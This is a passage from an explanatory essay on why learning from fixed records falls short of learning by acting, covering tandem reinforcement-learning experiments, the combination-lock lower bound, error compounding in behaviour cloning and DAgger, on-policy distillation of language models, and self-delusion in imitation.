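The remaining possible cause was the way a network generalises. A table with a separate entry for every situation and action avoids the problem if each entry has enough data, because changing one entry doesn't affect the others, whereas training a network on one situation can also change its output for others. Ostrovski and colleagues limited how much the passive network could change by giving it some of the active network's five layers and letting it train only the rest. The more layers it was given, the better it did, and when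 it trained only the last one it matched the active network. Their results on network size are hard to use because they write in the main text that wider networks have a smaller gap and deeper ones a larger gap, but describe the reverse in the appendix.

Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, found the same failure with two different procedures for updating the weights. Ostrovski was a co-author, so this was not an independent check. They also repeated the experiment with copied networks, using two learning rules that estimate how well the recorded policy does instead of looking for a better one. The copies still got worse, but on most games they lost less than with the standard rule. Ostrovski and colleagues had found the decline just as severe with one of those rules, so it is more certain that the copies get worse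 than by how much.

Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that learning to act is unstable on almost any fixed data unless something strongly restrains the network. That is a broad claim to base on video games and a few small control problems. In their next experiment, they let both networks play and store their own data, and mixed some of the passive network's data into its training batches. When that data made up 10% to 20% of the batches, the performance gap between the networks shrank substantially, and at half it disappeared. A small share can help this much because a network that overestimates an action and then takes it immediately produces data that corrects the mistake, while another network's play may include such data only by chance.

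### Systems that learn a model of their surroundings

Some systems first learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen after each action, and then train their policy on sequences that the model generates. They might learn well from records, because the way a robot's leg responds to its motor does not depend on who gave the command. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) on 31 tasks, which involved moving simulated robots around, handling objects with them, or playing simple video games.

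An experiment with DreamerV3 compared three agents. An active agent collected a million steps of its own. A tandem agent trained on the same batches in the same order. A passive agent had the active agent's complete record from the beginning. The two offline agents generally did worse than the active one, especially the tandem agent. The passive agent sometimes learned faster at first, because its data already included successful attempts, but in some tasks its scores later became erratic or fell.

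In one task, the agent had to steer a ball through a maze, and only the active agent learned to do it. Places along the active agent's final route had a median of 650 visits in the recorded data, compared with 54.5 for the passive agent's route and 37 for the tandem agent's, so the latter two had wandered into parts of the maze that the records hardly covered. At one point the passive agent's world model produced an image of the ball near the goal when the ball was actually far away in an unfamiliar area. A policy trained on such images learns to pursue successes that the model has wrongly predicted.

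The world model was not the only source of error. When Chen and colleagues gave the tandem agent an exact copy of the active agent's world model at every step, its policy still did worse than the active agent's. The gap was minimal in some tasks and large in others.

Chen and colleagues also trained a passive agent on only the second half of the active agent's record, which they treated as expert data because the agent was more skilled by then. It scored even lower than a passive agent trained on the whole record. Good attempts tend to follow the same few routes, so after one wrong move the learner is in a situation the records don't cover. The test didn't use human demonstrations, but records from people who always do a task well would have similar gaps.

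Exploration data filled many of the gaps. Chen and colleagues rewarded the collecting agent for visiting situations where several predictors disagreed. They also tried a mixture,

$$r = w_{\text{task}}\,r_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{expl}}\,r_{\text{disagreement}},$$

with weights that sum to one. Passive agents trained on pure exploration generally beat the agent that had collected the data, and on some tasks they matched an active agent trained for the task itself. On two hard tasks, making a four-legged robot run and having an arm pick up and place an object, pure exploration gave much worse results than data collected for the task. Much of what the explorer had done there was irrelevant. Equal weights for task and exploration improved the running robot, but the best weights differed between tasks.

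So a passive learner can gain from another agent's exploration, provided that agent explored broadly enough and in the right places. Similarly, young children learned the rule about blocks when Liquin and Gopnik chose an informative set for them.

Like the Atari networks, these agents recovered with a little experience of their own. A passive agent regained the active agent's performance when it collected 2,000 steps for every 20,000 steps of training, so that its own data came to 10% of the original record. Chen and colleagues then tried to collect such data only when needed. Every 5,000 steps, they tested the agent and compared its world model's errors on its own behaviour with those on recorded behaviour. If the errors on its own behaviour were more than 1.35 times as large, the agent collected 2,000 more steps. With this method, the agent's own data averaged 5.67% across the 31 tasks,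 with 9.8% for picking up and placing an object and 0.5% for a version of Space Invaders.

The 5.67% does not include the test runs. Each test consisted of four episodes, so in a task with 500-step episodes, a million steps of training would involve about 400,000 steps of testing. The agent didn't train on those steps, but a real robot would still have to perform them. Chen and colleagues suggest testing less often. The 10% from the fixed schedule is a better guide to the total amount of interaction.

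### A lock with a million combinations

Better networks might fix some of these failures, but there are also limits that apply to any learning method. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, consider a collector who fixes a rule for acting before seeing anything of the environment, then follows it for many episodes. From the records, the learner must find a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. With $A$ actions, $S$ situations and $H$ steps per episode, the number of episodes needed in the worst case is at least of order

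$$\frac{A^{\min(S-1,\,H)}}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

The proof uses a kind of combination lock. An example lock has ten positions and four buttons, with one right button at each position. Pressing the right button moves the lock to the next position, and pressing any other button jams it until the next episode. The ten positions and the jammed state make 11 situations, so $S-1$ is 10, and $H$ is also 10. There are $4^{10}=1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, so someone pressing buttons at random opens the lock about once in a million episodes.

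A passive learner can learn half the combination from the records well before then, because the first five right presses appear together in about one episode in 1,024. The later positions take many more episodes to learn because the collector rarely reaches them. An active learner can use what it knows to go straight to the first unknown position and try a button there. It makes at most three wrong presses per position, so it opens the lock by the 31st episode.

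| Positions in the lock | Average episodes until random pressing opens it | Most episodes an active learner can need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 7 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 16 |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 31 |

The $\varepsilon^2$ comes from uncertainty about the reward for opening the lock. In the proof, this reward is noisy and averages either slightly above or slightly below zero, and the learner has to decide whether opening the lock is worthwhile. With a permitted error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Xiao and colleagues' formula gives at least 21 million episodes for the ten-position lock. An active learner can do it in about 100 episodes by finding the combination and then opening the lock about 70 times to measure the reward.

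The collector can't avoid this by favouring certain buttons. If one button gets 70% of the presses and the others 10% each, a lock that uses only the less-pressed buttons opens once in ten billion episodes. Starting with a nearly optimal policy doesn't help either if the aim is to close the remaining gap.

In a task with a single step, the exponent is one. Pressing buttons at random then tries each of the four a quarter of the time, and passive and active collection do about equally well. The exponent also stays small in a long task with few situations. With four actions, three situations and a hundred steps, $A^{\min(S-1,H)}$ is only 16. The amount of data needed becomes very large only when a task has both many steps and many situations.

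It also falls sharply if something, such as a simulator, can put the learner straight into any situation. Forty trials, one for each button at each position, would then reveal the whole combination, and the learner wouldn't need to choose any of them. The lock is hard because the collector has to reach the later positions from the start without knowing which buttons lead there.

### Better records

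Larger and more varied records help, though not always enough. In 2020 Agarwal and colleagues obtained strong offline results on Atari games, which seem to contradict the tandem experiments. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the difference to the amount of data, since Agarwal's networks could use a full training run of 200 million steps, while the tandem networks sampled only from the latest million. When they gave the passive network a longer history, it did somewhat better, but mostly this delayed the point at which it fell behind. Gulcehre and colleagues trained networks on different fractions of a large collection of Atari records. Performance collapsed with 5% of the records and generally improved with more. In Zaxxon, however, the network trained on all the records ended up worse than the one trained on half.

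A second way to improve records is to include more information about each situation. Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network to copy the active network's estimates for every action, including actions the active network didn't take. This greatly reduced the gap but closed it in only some games. In the earlier test with identical targets, the passive network received the same estimates only for the actions the active network had taken. Similarly, some players learned what every bee was like, while others learned only about the bees they approached. But the estimates for actions nobody took have to come from a trained network, and in these experiments that network had learned by playing.

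A third option is to make the learner cautious. Some methods lower the estimates for actions that are rare in the records, and others keep the policy close to the recorded one. The tandem networks had no such protection, so their failure is weaker evidence about methods built for offline use. Gulcehre and colleagues also found that offline learning can do better than plain imitation on their Atari records. But a cautious learner still can't discover the lock's last button. Xiao and colleagues do not expect cautious methods to have a major advantage in the worst case. They also criticise the standard tests because nearly all the promising results come from records of a policy that was already close to the best. Someone tackling a new problem usually has no such records.

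### Which lessons apply to language models

A language model in pretraining doesn't estimate the rewards of untried actions and choose the one with the highest estimate, so the mechanism that made the passive networks fail is absent. Chen and colleagues draw a similar contrast with ordinary prediction tasks such as image classification, where networks with different random starts usually perform about equally well after training on the same data. The tandem results are therefore weak evidence that pretraining on a fixed corpus harms a model's ability to predict text.

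Preference tuning on a fixed set of answers is a closer match. Training changes the probabilities of many answers, including ones that nobody has compared, so a model could drift towards a bad answer without being corrected. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Tang and colleagues of the gap between online and offline methods for this kind of training, but did not test language models themselves. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers does provide correction, at least for the questions the developers include.

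The 10% figures don't necessarily apply to language models. They come from networks that learned one game or one robot task from scratch, with at most a few hundred million steps of data. A language model starts reinforcement learning after reading trillions of tokens on almost every subject, so it may need a much smaller share of its own data, or a larger one on tasks that people rarely describe.

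The combination lock example needs similar care, because Xiao and colleagues assume a collector who doesn't know the environment, whereas people often write about things they already understand. If someone has published the combination, a model needs to read it only once. The lock is also a worst case, because the right button at one position gives no clue about the next. Most real tasks have patterns that carry over, such as menus that work alike in different programs.

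The comparison is strongest for long tasks whose solutions nobody has written down, such as navigating a company's new accounting software. The model or somebody else has to try the options, as with the wiring of the two lamps, but here they must first get through the earlier screens to reach each option.

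## How small errors grow when a system imitates

A learner can avoid overrating untried actions by copying an expert instead of estimating what actions are worth. In *behaviour cloning*, the learner uses recorded examples to predict which action an expert took in each situation. Pretraining has the same form, with the next token as the action and the people who wrote the text as the experts. The method needs no rewards or experiments, but a small mistake can take the learner into a situation that the expert never met.

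Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how small errors grow using a racing game on a track that floats in space. A person steered a kart, and a simple program learned to predict the joystick's position from a small image of the screen, five times a second. Suppose the person always keeps to the middle and the program steers slightly too far left on one bend. The next image shows the track from an angle that rarely appears in the recorded laps, so the program's next prediction is less reliable. If it makes another mistake, the kart moves closer to the edge and the view becomes even less like those in the recorded laps. The program has no examples of a driver returning to the middle, because the person never left it.

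Adding more of the person's laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. Chen and colleagues' simulated robots had a similar problem when they learned only from skilled attempts.

### Why the loss can grow with the square of the horizon

Suppose a task has $H$ steps, and the clone can lose at most one point at each. As long as it has made no mistake, it picks a different action from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. In the worst case it never finds its way back after a mistake, and loses a point at every remaining step. The first mistake happens at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$ points. The average loss is therefore

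$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(H-t+1)\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\big(H+(H-1)+\dots+1\big)=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}.$$

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use this argument to explain why errors compound. With 100 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand per step, the clone completes the task without a mistake about 90% of the time. It still loses 4.9 points on average, because a mistake usually loses many points. If each mistake lost only one point, the average loss would be 0.1.

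| Steps in the task | Average loss if the clone never recovers | Average loss if each mistake costs one point |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.3 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 70.5 | 0.4 |

Doubling the length of the task roughly quadruples the loss in the middle column.

The general bound, which Ross and Bagnell proved in an earlier paper, is twice as large. It limits the loss to at most $\varepsilon H^2$, or 10 points for the 100-step task. Their $\varepsilon$ is an average over all the steps, so the mistakes may all come at the start. A clone with a 10% chance of a mistake at step one and none afterwards also has an average error rate of one in a thousand, but it loses all 100 points a tenth of the time, or 10 points on average.

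### Letting the learner drive

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works in rounds:

1. The expert drives, and the learner trains on the record.
2. The learner drives. For every situation it reaches, the expert gives the action it would have taken, but the learner's own action goes ahead.
3. The learner retrains on all the data so far, including the expert's first laps.
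4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and at the end the developers keep the version that did best in testing.

The learner's own driving now determines which situations it gets answers about, so it learns from the mistakes it tends to make. In the racing game, each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did.

The expert in *Super Mario Bros.* was a planning program that could simulate the consequences of every move. It always jumped over obstacles from some distance away, so its clone never learned what to do when Mario stood right against one. Mario often got stuck there. A DAgger learner got stuck too, but the expert then showed it how to get out. After 20 rounds of training, its Mario covered about 3,000 of the roughly 4,250 units in an average stage.

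DAgger helped less when a program read handwritten words letter by letter and used each guess to help with the next. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger gave 85.5%. A wrong guess changes only a small part of what the program sees next, so errors grow less.

To see why the loss can now grow linearly, let $u$ be the most that a single wrong action can cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. Imagine that the learner drives for the first 60 steps and the expert finishes, and compare this with a run in which the learner drives for only 59. The two runs differ in one decision. The learner's choice differs from the expert's with probability $\varepsilon$ on average, and the difference costs at most $u$. It takes $H$ such changes to get from a run that the expert drives entirely to one that the learner drives entirely, so the loss is at most

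$$u\,H\,\varepsilon.$$

If the expert could always repair a mistake by giving up five points, the loss in the 100-step task would be at most half a point. If a mistake can't be repaired, $u$ can be as large as 100, and the bound is 10 points again. Acting therefore helps most when mistakes are recoverable.

The $\varepsilon$ in this formula is the error rate in situations the learner itself reaches, and DAgger is designed to make that rate small. Ross and colleagues prove that, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, at least one version of the learner does nearly as well as the best single policy could on all the situations collected. If no policy the learner can represent handles all those situations, the error stays high.

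DAgger also needs an expert to say what to do in every situation the learner reaches. Fifteen laps of the kart produce about 15,000 images for the expert to label. A child who overfills a cup can see her mistake from the milk on the table without an expert's help, though she still has to work out what to do instead.

### When copying does as well

Rajaraman and colleagues showed that acting does not always help. They consider a learner with $N$ episodes of experience in a task with $S$ situations. In the worst case its loss is at least of order

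$$\frac{S\,H^2}{N},$$

even if it can act and ask the expert what to do at every step. Behaviour cloning already achieves this rate when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation at the same step, so in the worst case DAgger cannot do better. The learner will probably reach some situation that never came up in training. There it knows neither what the expert would do nor where each action leads, and the worst case is a task in which a wrong guess costs it all the remaining steps. Mistakes in such a task cannot be repaired, so the result is consistent with DAgger's linear bound.

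Knowing where each action leads helps. With an exact simulator, a learner can reduce the loss to order $S H^{3/2}/N$ if the expert's actions do not vary at random. For a 100-step task, $H^{3/2}$ is 1,000 and $H^2$ is 10,000. The learner copies the expert wherever the records show the expert's action. In other situations, it uses the simulator to find actions that lead to the same places about as often as the expert reached them in a second set of records.

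Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, identify conditions under which copying alone avoids the quadratic loss. The clone has to minimise the logarithmic loss, which is the same formula that developers use for supervised fine-tuning. Let $R$ be the largest total reward for an episode, $n$ the number of recorded episodes and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the clone's loss compared with the expert is at most

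$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

The horizon $H$ does not appear in this formula. With a million candidates, 1,400 recorded episodes and 95% confidence, the clone loses at most about a tenth of the possible reward, whether the task has 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a point, the possible reward $R$ equals $H$, so the loss grows linearly with the horizon, as it does for DAgger.

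The older analysis estimated the error per step and multiplied it by the number of steps. Foster and colleagues instead estimate the chance that the clone departs from the expert anywhere in an episode. Until the first departure, the clone and the expert are in the same situations, so that chance is the same whichever of them is acting, and the expert's records are enough to estimate it.

The result requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates and that the learner use the same parameters at every step, as a language model does. If each step had its own parameters, the number of candidates would multiply with every step, its logarithm would grow in proportion to $H$, and the loss would again be quadratic in $H$. Rajaraman and colleagues' bound applies to a learner of that kind, which cannot use an example from step 5 at step 6.

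The expert must also be predictable. When the expert chooses at random between actions, one disagreement with the expert no longer shows that a candidate policy is wrong. Foster and colleagues prove that the learner may need on the order of $H^2$ episodes, even if there are only two candidates and it can act for itself and ask the expert what to do. The growth is linear again if no single action changes the outcome much. Human text is closer to the random case, because people continue the same sentence in many ways.

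Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks on tasks of different lengths. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game BeamRider, the reward the clone lost, as a share of the expert's reward, did not grow as the task lengthened from 50 to 500 steps, and in BeamRider it fell slightly. But when a small language model had to close a series of brackets in the right order, longer tasks did lead to larger losses. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the expert's rule becoming more complicated, because the expert network's weights were larger for longer sequences, though weight size is only a rough measure of complexity. The clone and expert also had the same architecture, so the clone could always represent the expert's policy, which is much harder to guarantee when the expert is a person.

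Foster and colleagues also construct a task in which exploring helps and DAgger does not. One situation reveals which of two possible experts the learner should copy, but neither expert ever goes there. A learner that deliberately visits it can identify the right expert almost at once, while a clone and a DAgger learner both need many episodes. DAgger trains a learner on the situations its own mistakes lead to, but does not direct it to informative ones.

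### One wrong word in a long answer

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text that people wrote. When it later generates text, it continues its own output, which may contain mistakes that people seldom make. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias.

Small errors can have a large effect even on a trivial task. Suppose each symbol in a sequence of zeros and ones should repeat the one before it, and a model copies wrongly 1% of the time. If it always works from the correct previous symbol, it gets one symbol in 100 wrong on average. If it works from its own previous symbol, one slip makes all the following symbols wrong until another slip undoes it. About 29 of 100 symbols are then wrong, according to a formula that Ross and colleagues cite from a 2006 paper by Kääriäinen.

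Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, has argued since 2023 that a similar effect dooms models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is still right is

$$(1-e)^n.$$

| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
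| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model never corrects one, like the kart that never gets back to the middle of the track.

Errors can instead cluster. Suppose a model writes ten answers of 10,000 tokens each, gets nine entirely right, and makes 100 errors in the tenth. Its average error rate is 0.1% per token. At that rate, the formula predicts that 0.005% of answers will be entirely right, but 90% are. Errors may well cluster in practice, because a model that misreads a question is likely to go wrong in many places.

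Correction matters just as much. A model can write a wrong line in a calculation, detect that the total is implausible, and redo the calculation. If it repairs a share $c$ of its errors, the chance of a correct answer becomes $(1-e(1-c))^n$. With an error rate of 0.1% and 99% of errors repaired, an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about 90% of the time. The chance of a correct answer therefore depends on the rate of unrepaired errors, much as the growth of the loss in DAgger's bound depends on $u$.

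Measurements on long tasks rule out the more pessimistic rows of the table for current models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

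If a 16-hour task takes a model 200,000 tokens, then under LeCun's formula the model could make only about 3.5 unrepaired errors per million tokens and still succeed half the time. The measurements do not show whether recent models make fewer errors or repair more of them. They do not show that pretraining solved the problem either, because developers also train these models on reward, and in many tasks the model can run a program and read the error message. LeCun's formula describes a real danger for a system that gets neither kind of feedback, but it does not set a fixed limit on task length.

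### A teacher that corrects the student's own text

Developers often train a small model, the student, to imitate a stronger one, the teacher. In behaviour cloning, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answers, and at every token the teacher supplies its own probabilities for each possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, report that the developers of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 all use on-policy distillation.

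The resemblance to DAgger is close, because the learner acts and the expert comments on the situations that the learner reaches. In a common version, the correction for the student's token $y_t$ is

$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is the question and the student's text so far, $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_\theta$ is the student. This number takes the place of the advantage in the formula for reinforcement learning. If the student gave a token a 10% chance and the teacher gives it 40%, $A_t$ is 1.4 and the token becomes more likely. If the student gave it 50% and the teacher gives it 1%, $A_t$ is −3.9 and it becomes less likely. The student gets such a correction for every token, whereas a reward usually scores only the whole answer.

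Armandpour and colleagues tested where these corrections point in the right direction. They had two small Qwen3 models answer reading-comprehension and general-knowledge questions. At points where an answer could continue in different ways, they generated many continuations to see which next tokens most often led to a correct answer. They then compared the change that would most improve the student's chances of answering correctly with the change the teacher's probabilities would produce. A score of 1 means the two changes agree perfectly, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposite.

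The corrections were more useful on answers that turned out wrong. For the larger student on reading comprehension, the average score was 0.058 on wrong answers and 0.001 on right ones. In one of the four comparisons, the difference in average scores could have been due to chance. When the student is already heading toward a correct answer, the teacher's corrections may concern only style, such as writing "four" instead of "4". But all the scores are close to zero, so even on wrong answers most of the correction had little to do with getting the answer right.

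No single teacher or type of extra information worked best in every test. In some tests the teacher was the student itself with a correct solution in its prompt. Replacing that solution with a summary nearly doubled the larger student's score but slightly lowered the score of the smaller one, which seemed to need every step. Adding a wrong solution for contrast lowered scores on easy questions and raised them on hard mathematics. Armandpour and colleagues measured only the direction of the corrections and did not train models with them, so a higher score might not lead to a better student.

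On-policy distillation can also make a student worse. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, describe students that came to agree closely with the teacher, token by token, while their answers became long and repetitive. One reason is that the student corrects only tokens it has written. If the student gives a written token probability $p$, one small update changes that probability by an amount roughly proportional to

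$$|A_t|\,p\,(1-p)^2.$$

For the same $A_t$, a token with a probability of one in a thousand moves about 150 times less than one with a probability of a third. The student also seldom writes such a token. The student can therefore fail to learn a word it hardly ever uses, even when the teacher strongly prefers it.

In one teacher-student pairing, the teacher gave almost no probability to the token the student used to end its text. Training made that token less likely but did not teach the student the teacher's preferred way of stopping. Because all positions share the same weights, this correction also affected the student's other tokens. It had the largest such effect of any correction, accounting for 32% of the influence between the 200 positions that Zhang and colleagues examined.

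Ordinary imitation helps here because fine-tuning the student first on fixed examples makes the teacher's preferred words probable enough for later corrections to work. Zhang and colleagues also changed the loss at points where the student gave those words too little probability, weighting each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. Compared with the common version, this raised average scores by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points on mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 on programming.

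A teacher may also be a poor guide when the student's text is confused. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Teacher Should Think Ahead*, let a teacher continue from points in a student's answers. The teacher became more certain as it wrote, but it did not become more certain when the student did the writing. The student could therefore learn from several tokens of the teacher's continuation instead of just one. But the longer the teacher writes, the further the text drifts from anything the student would produce, which is the original problem with cloning. Zhou and colleagues bound the error of a continuation of $m$ tokens by

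$$\frac{A}{m}+B\,\kappa\,m,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how far teacher and student disagree per token, and $A$ and $B$ are constants for the pair. The bound is smallest at $m=\sqrt{A/(B\kappa)}$, so four times as much disagreement halves the best length. They report that adapting the length to each point improved on the standard method in mathematics and programming.

As with the kart, some errors in a student's answer are easier to repair than others. *Not Every Divergence Should Be Suppressed* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 200 points at which a student had made an error in a competition mathematics problem. It compared letting the teacher continue from the error with letting it go back and try again. In 65 cases the teacher succeeded at least half the time by continuing. In 34 cases continuing rarely or never worked, but going back did. The other 101 cases were unclear. The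 size of the disagreement between student and teacher was a poor guide to which choice was better.

Using this information to decide when to go back gave a success rate of 57.8% on new problems, compared with 51.7% for the best alternative. But the method used about three times as much teacher text in training, on only 30 problems, so the extra teaching may explain the gain.

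## When a model treats its own actions as evidence

The errors in the racing game came from imperfect imitation, so a program that predicted the driver better would have made fewer of them. A different error remains even with perfect prediction and unlimited records. Experts often act on information that the records leave out, and a model trained on those records learns to infer that information from the expert's actions. This inference is correct when the expert is acting, but the model may also draw it from its own action, even though it acted without that information. This error of treating one's own action as evidence about the world is called *self-delusion*.

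### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains the error with two closed boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. The records show which box the expert opened and what was in it, but not what the expert knew beforehand. Half of the records therefore read "box 1, prize", half read "box 2, prize", and none includes a frog.

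A model can learn to predict these records perfectly. Before the expert acts, the model gives each box a 50% chance of holding the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts a prize with certainty, and it is always right. A larger model or a million more records would not change these predictions.

Now the model has to choose. It can't see where the prize is, so it copies the expert's proportions and picks at random, say box 1. Let $\theta$ be the number of the box with the prize and $a$ the number of the box that the model opens. If the model treats the opening as something it observed, Bayes' rule gives

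$$P(\theta=1\mid a=1)=\frac{1\cdot\frac12}{1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12}=1.$$

The 1 is the chance that the expert would open box 1 if the prize were in box 1, and the 0 is the chance that the expert would open it if the prize were in box 2. The model now assigns probability 1 to finding a prize, and it would have done the same if it had picked box 2, but half the time it finds a frog.

The correct calculation treats the opening as an intervention, which Pearl's notation writes as $do(a=1)$. The model picked at random, so its chance of opening box 1 was one half wherever the prize was:

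$$P(\theta=1\mid do(a=1))=\frac{\frac12\cdot\frac12}{\frac12\cdot\frac12+\frac12\cdot\frac12}=\frac12.$$

The chance of a prize is then $1\cdot\frac12+0\cdot\frac12=\frac12$. If a frog jumps out, this model implies that the prize is in the other box. The deluded model assigned the frog a probability of zero, so applying Bayes' rule would mean dividing zero by zero.

In general, after an action $a$ and a result $o$, the two ways of updating are

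$$P(\theta\mid a,o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a),\qquad P(\theta\mid do(a),o)\propto P(\theta)\,P(o\mid\theta,a).$$

The second leaves out $P(a\mid\theta)$, the probability that an expert would take action $a$ if the world were like $\theta$. A system can therefore learn from the effects of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

The second formula depends on knowing that the prize was in its box before anyone opened it. If a host instead slipped the prize into whichever box the player reached for, opening box 1 would determine where the prize was, and the first answer would be right. As with the two lamps, both arrangements could produce the same records.

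### A losing machine that looks better and better

The error is worse when the model acts repeatedly, because each of its choices adds false evidence. Ortega and colleagues simulated a game with five slot machines, where the best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best but is a little careless, playing it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

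Suppose the imitator plays machine 3 first and loses. If it treats the play as its own choice, the chance that machine 3 is the best falls from 20% to about 8%. If it treats the play as an expert's, the chance rises to 33%, because an expert is six times as likely to play the best machine as any particular bad one, while a loss is only three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one. Each further loss treated this way doubles the odds that machine 3 is the best rather than any particular other machine. After five losses, the imitator gives machine 3 an 89% chance of being the best.

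In the simulation, two of the three imitators that made this error settled on a bad machine. One of them played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds and won five times. All three imitators that treated their plays as interventions were mostly playing the best machine by the end. Three runs of each kind are only an illustration, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) calls the same tendency "latching" and points out that the imitator can't avoid it by ignoring its history. That history is full of its own actions, but the imitator needs it to work out the hidden circumstances.

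The remedy amounts to a known method called Thompson sampling. The imitator draws a guess about the world at random according to its current probabilities, does what the expert would do if the guess were right, and then updates on the result alone. In the slot machine game, it starts by guessing each machine equally often, and after losing once on machine 3 it guesses that machine only 8% of the time. It still tries machines it is unsure about, so it explores without being separately instructed to.

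### When the problem disappears

If the boxes are made of glass, the model's observations include everything the expert saw. It opens box 1 because the prize is visible there, so the opening adds no information and both formulas give the same answer. Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible wherever the observations reveal nearly all the hidden information. Chess is an example, because the whole position is visible on the board.

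Text doesn't always include the information its writer relied on. A sum contains everything needed to work it out, but a person who names Maxwell as the author of a paper has usually seen the paper, and the sentence doesn't include that fact. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) uses the Maxwell example. A language model that is unsure who wrote the paper may guess "Maxwell". It then predicts what follows from text that names Maxwell, which in the corpus usually came from somebody who knew who the author was, so it may go on to describe Maxwell's motives for writing the paper.

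### Training with the model's own actions

To prevent the error, Ortega and colleagues propose a training procedure with two error signals. A program sets up a task and gives the expert hidden information that the model does not get. The model assigns a probability to each action the expert might take, samples its own action from those probabilities and carries it out. The expert then reveals what it would have done, and the model's loss is $-\log$ of the probability it had given to that action. This is the counterfactual signal, because the expert's action is never carried out. The factual signal is the model's error in predicting the result of its own action.

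With the boxes, the model would find frogs half the time and learn to predict them half the time. Ortega and colleagues prove that, if the network can represent the right answer and training finds it, the model's probabilities will treat its past actions as interventions. They report no experiments with this procedure.

Like DAgger, the procedure involves asking an expert about situations the learner reaches, but for a different reason. A learner that already predicts the expert perfectly has little to gain from DAgger's corrections, but it still needs this procedure if the expert has hidden information.

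Ortega and colleagues consider the same training an open problem when only records are available. If a record reads "box 2, prize" and the model picks box 1, the record doesn't show what was in box 1. Switching to a record that starts with box 1 doesn't help, because every such record ends with a prize. A corpus with every possible sequence wouldn't help either, because the hidden information still decided which sequences experts produced. Some assumption about that information has to come from outside the data.

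A learner that can act can discover without an expert that its predictions are wrong. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a padlock game in which a player flips one of 15 switches at a time. Ten settings were the same in every game and five changed. The recorded experts always knew the whole code, so a small network trained on their games learned the ten fixed settings, guessed the other five, and predicted success. The researchers then had the network play, marked the games it lost as failures, and trained it on them. A measure of the gap between its predictions and the true chance of success fell from 1.39 to 0.18 (zero means no gap).

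Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because better predictions about the lock do not reveal the five unknown settings. A network trained only on random play succeeded 0.05% of the time. The skill therefore came from the experts' records, and training on the network's own play removed most of the delusion. Marking the failures was essential. Ortega and colleagues warn that adding a model's own text to its corpus, as if people had written it, only confirms the model's errors.

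Douglas and colleagues also describe a related error, in which a system underestimates how well it will play later. In a three-round card game, three diamonds always win, any sequence that starts with a heart wins half the time, and everything else loses. Among random players who win, two-thirds started with a heart, because most players who start with a diamond fail to play two more. A model that imitates those winners also starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though it would win every time after starting with a diamond. Training the model on its own winning games gradually corrects this, raising the share of games that start with a diamond from a third to a half, then to two-thirds, then to four-fifths.

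### Do language models take their own words as fact?

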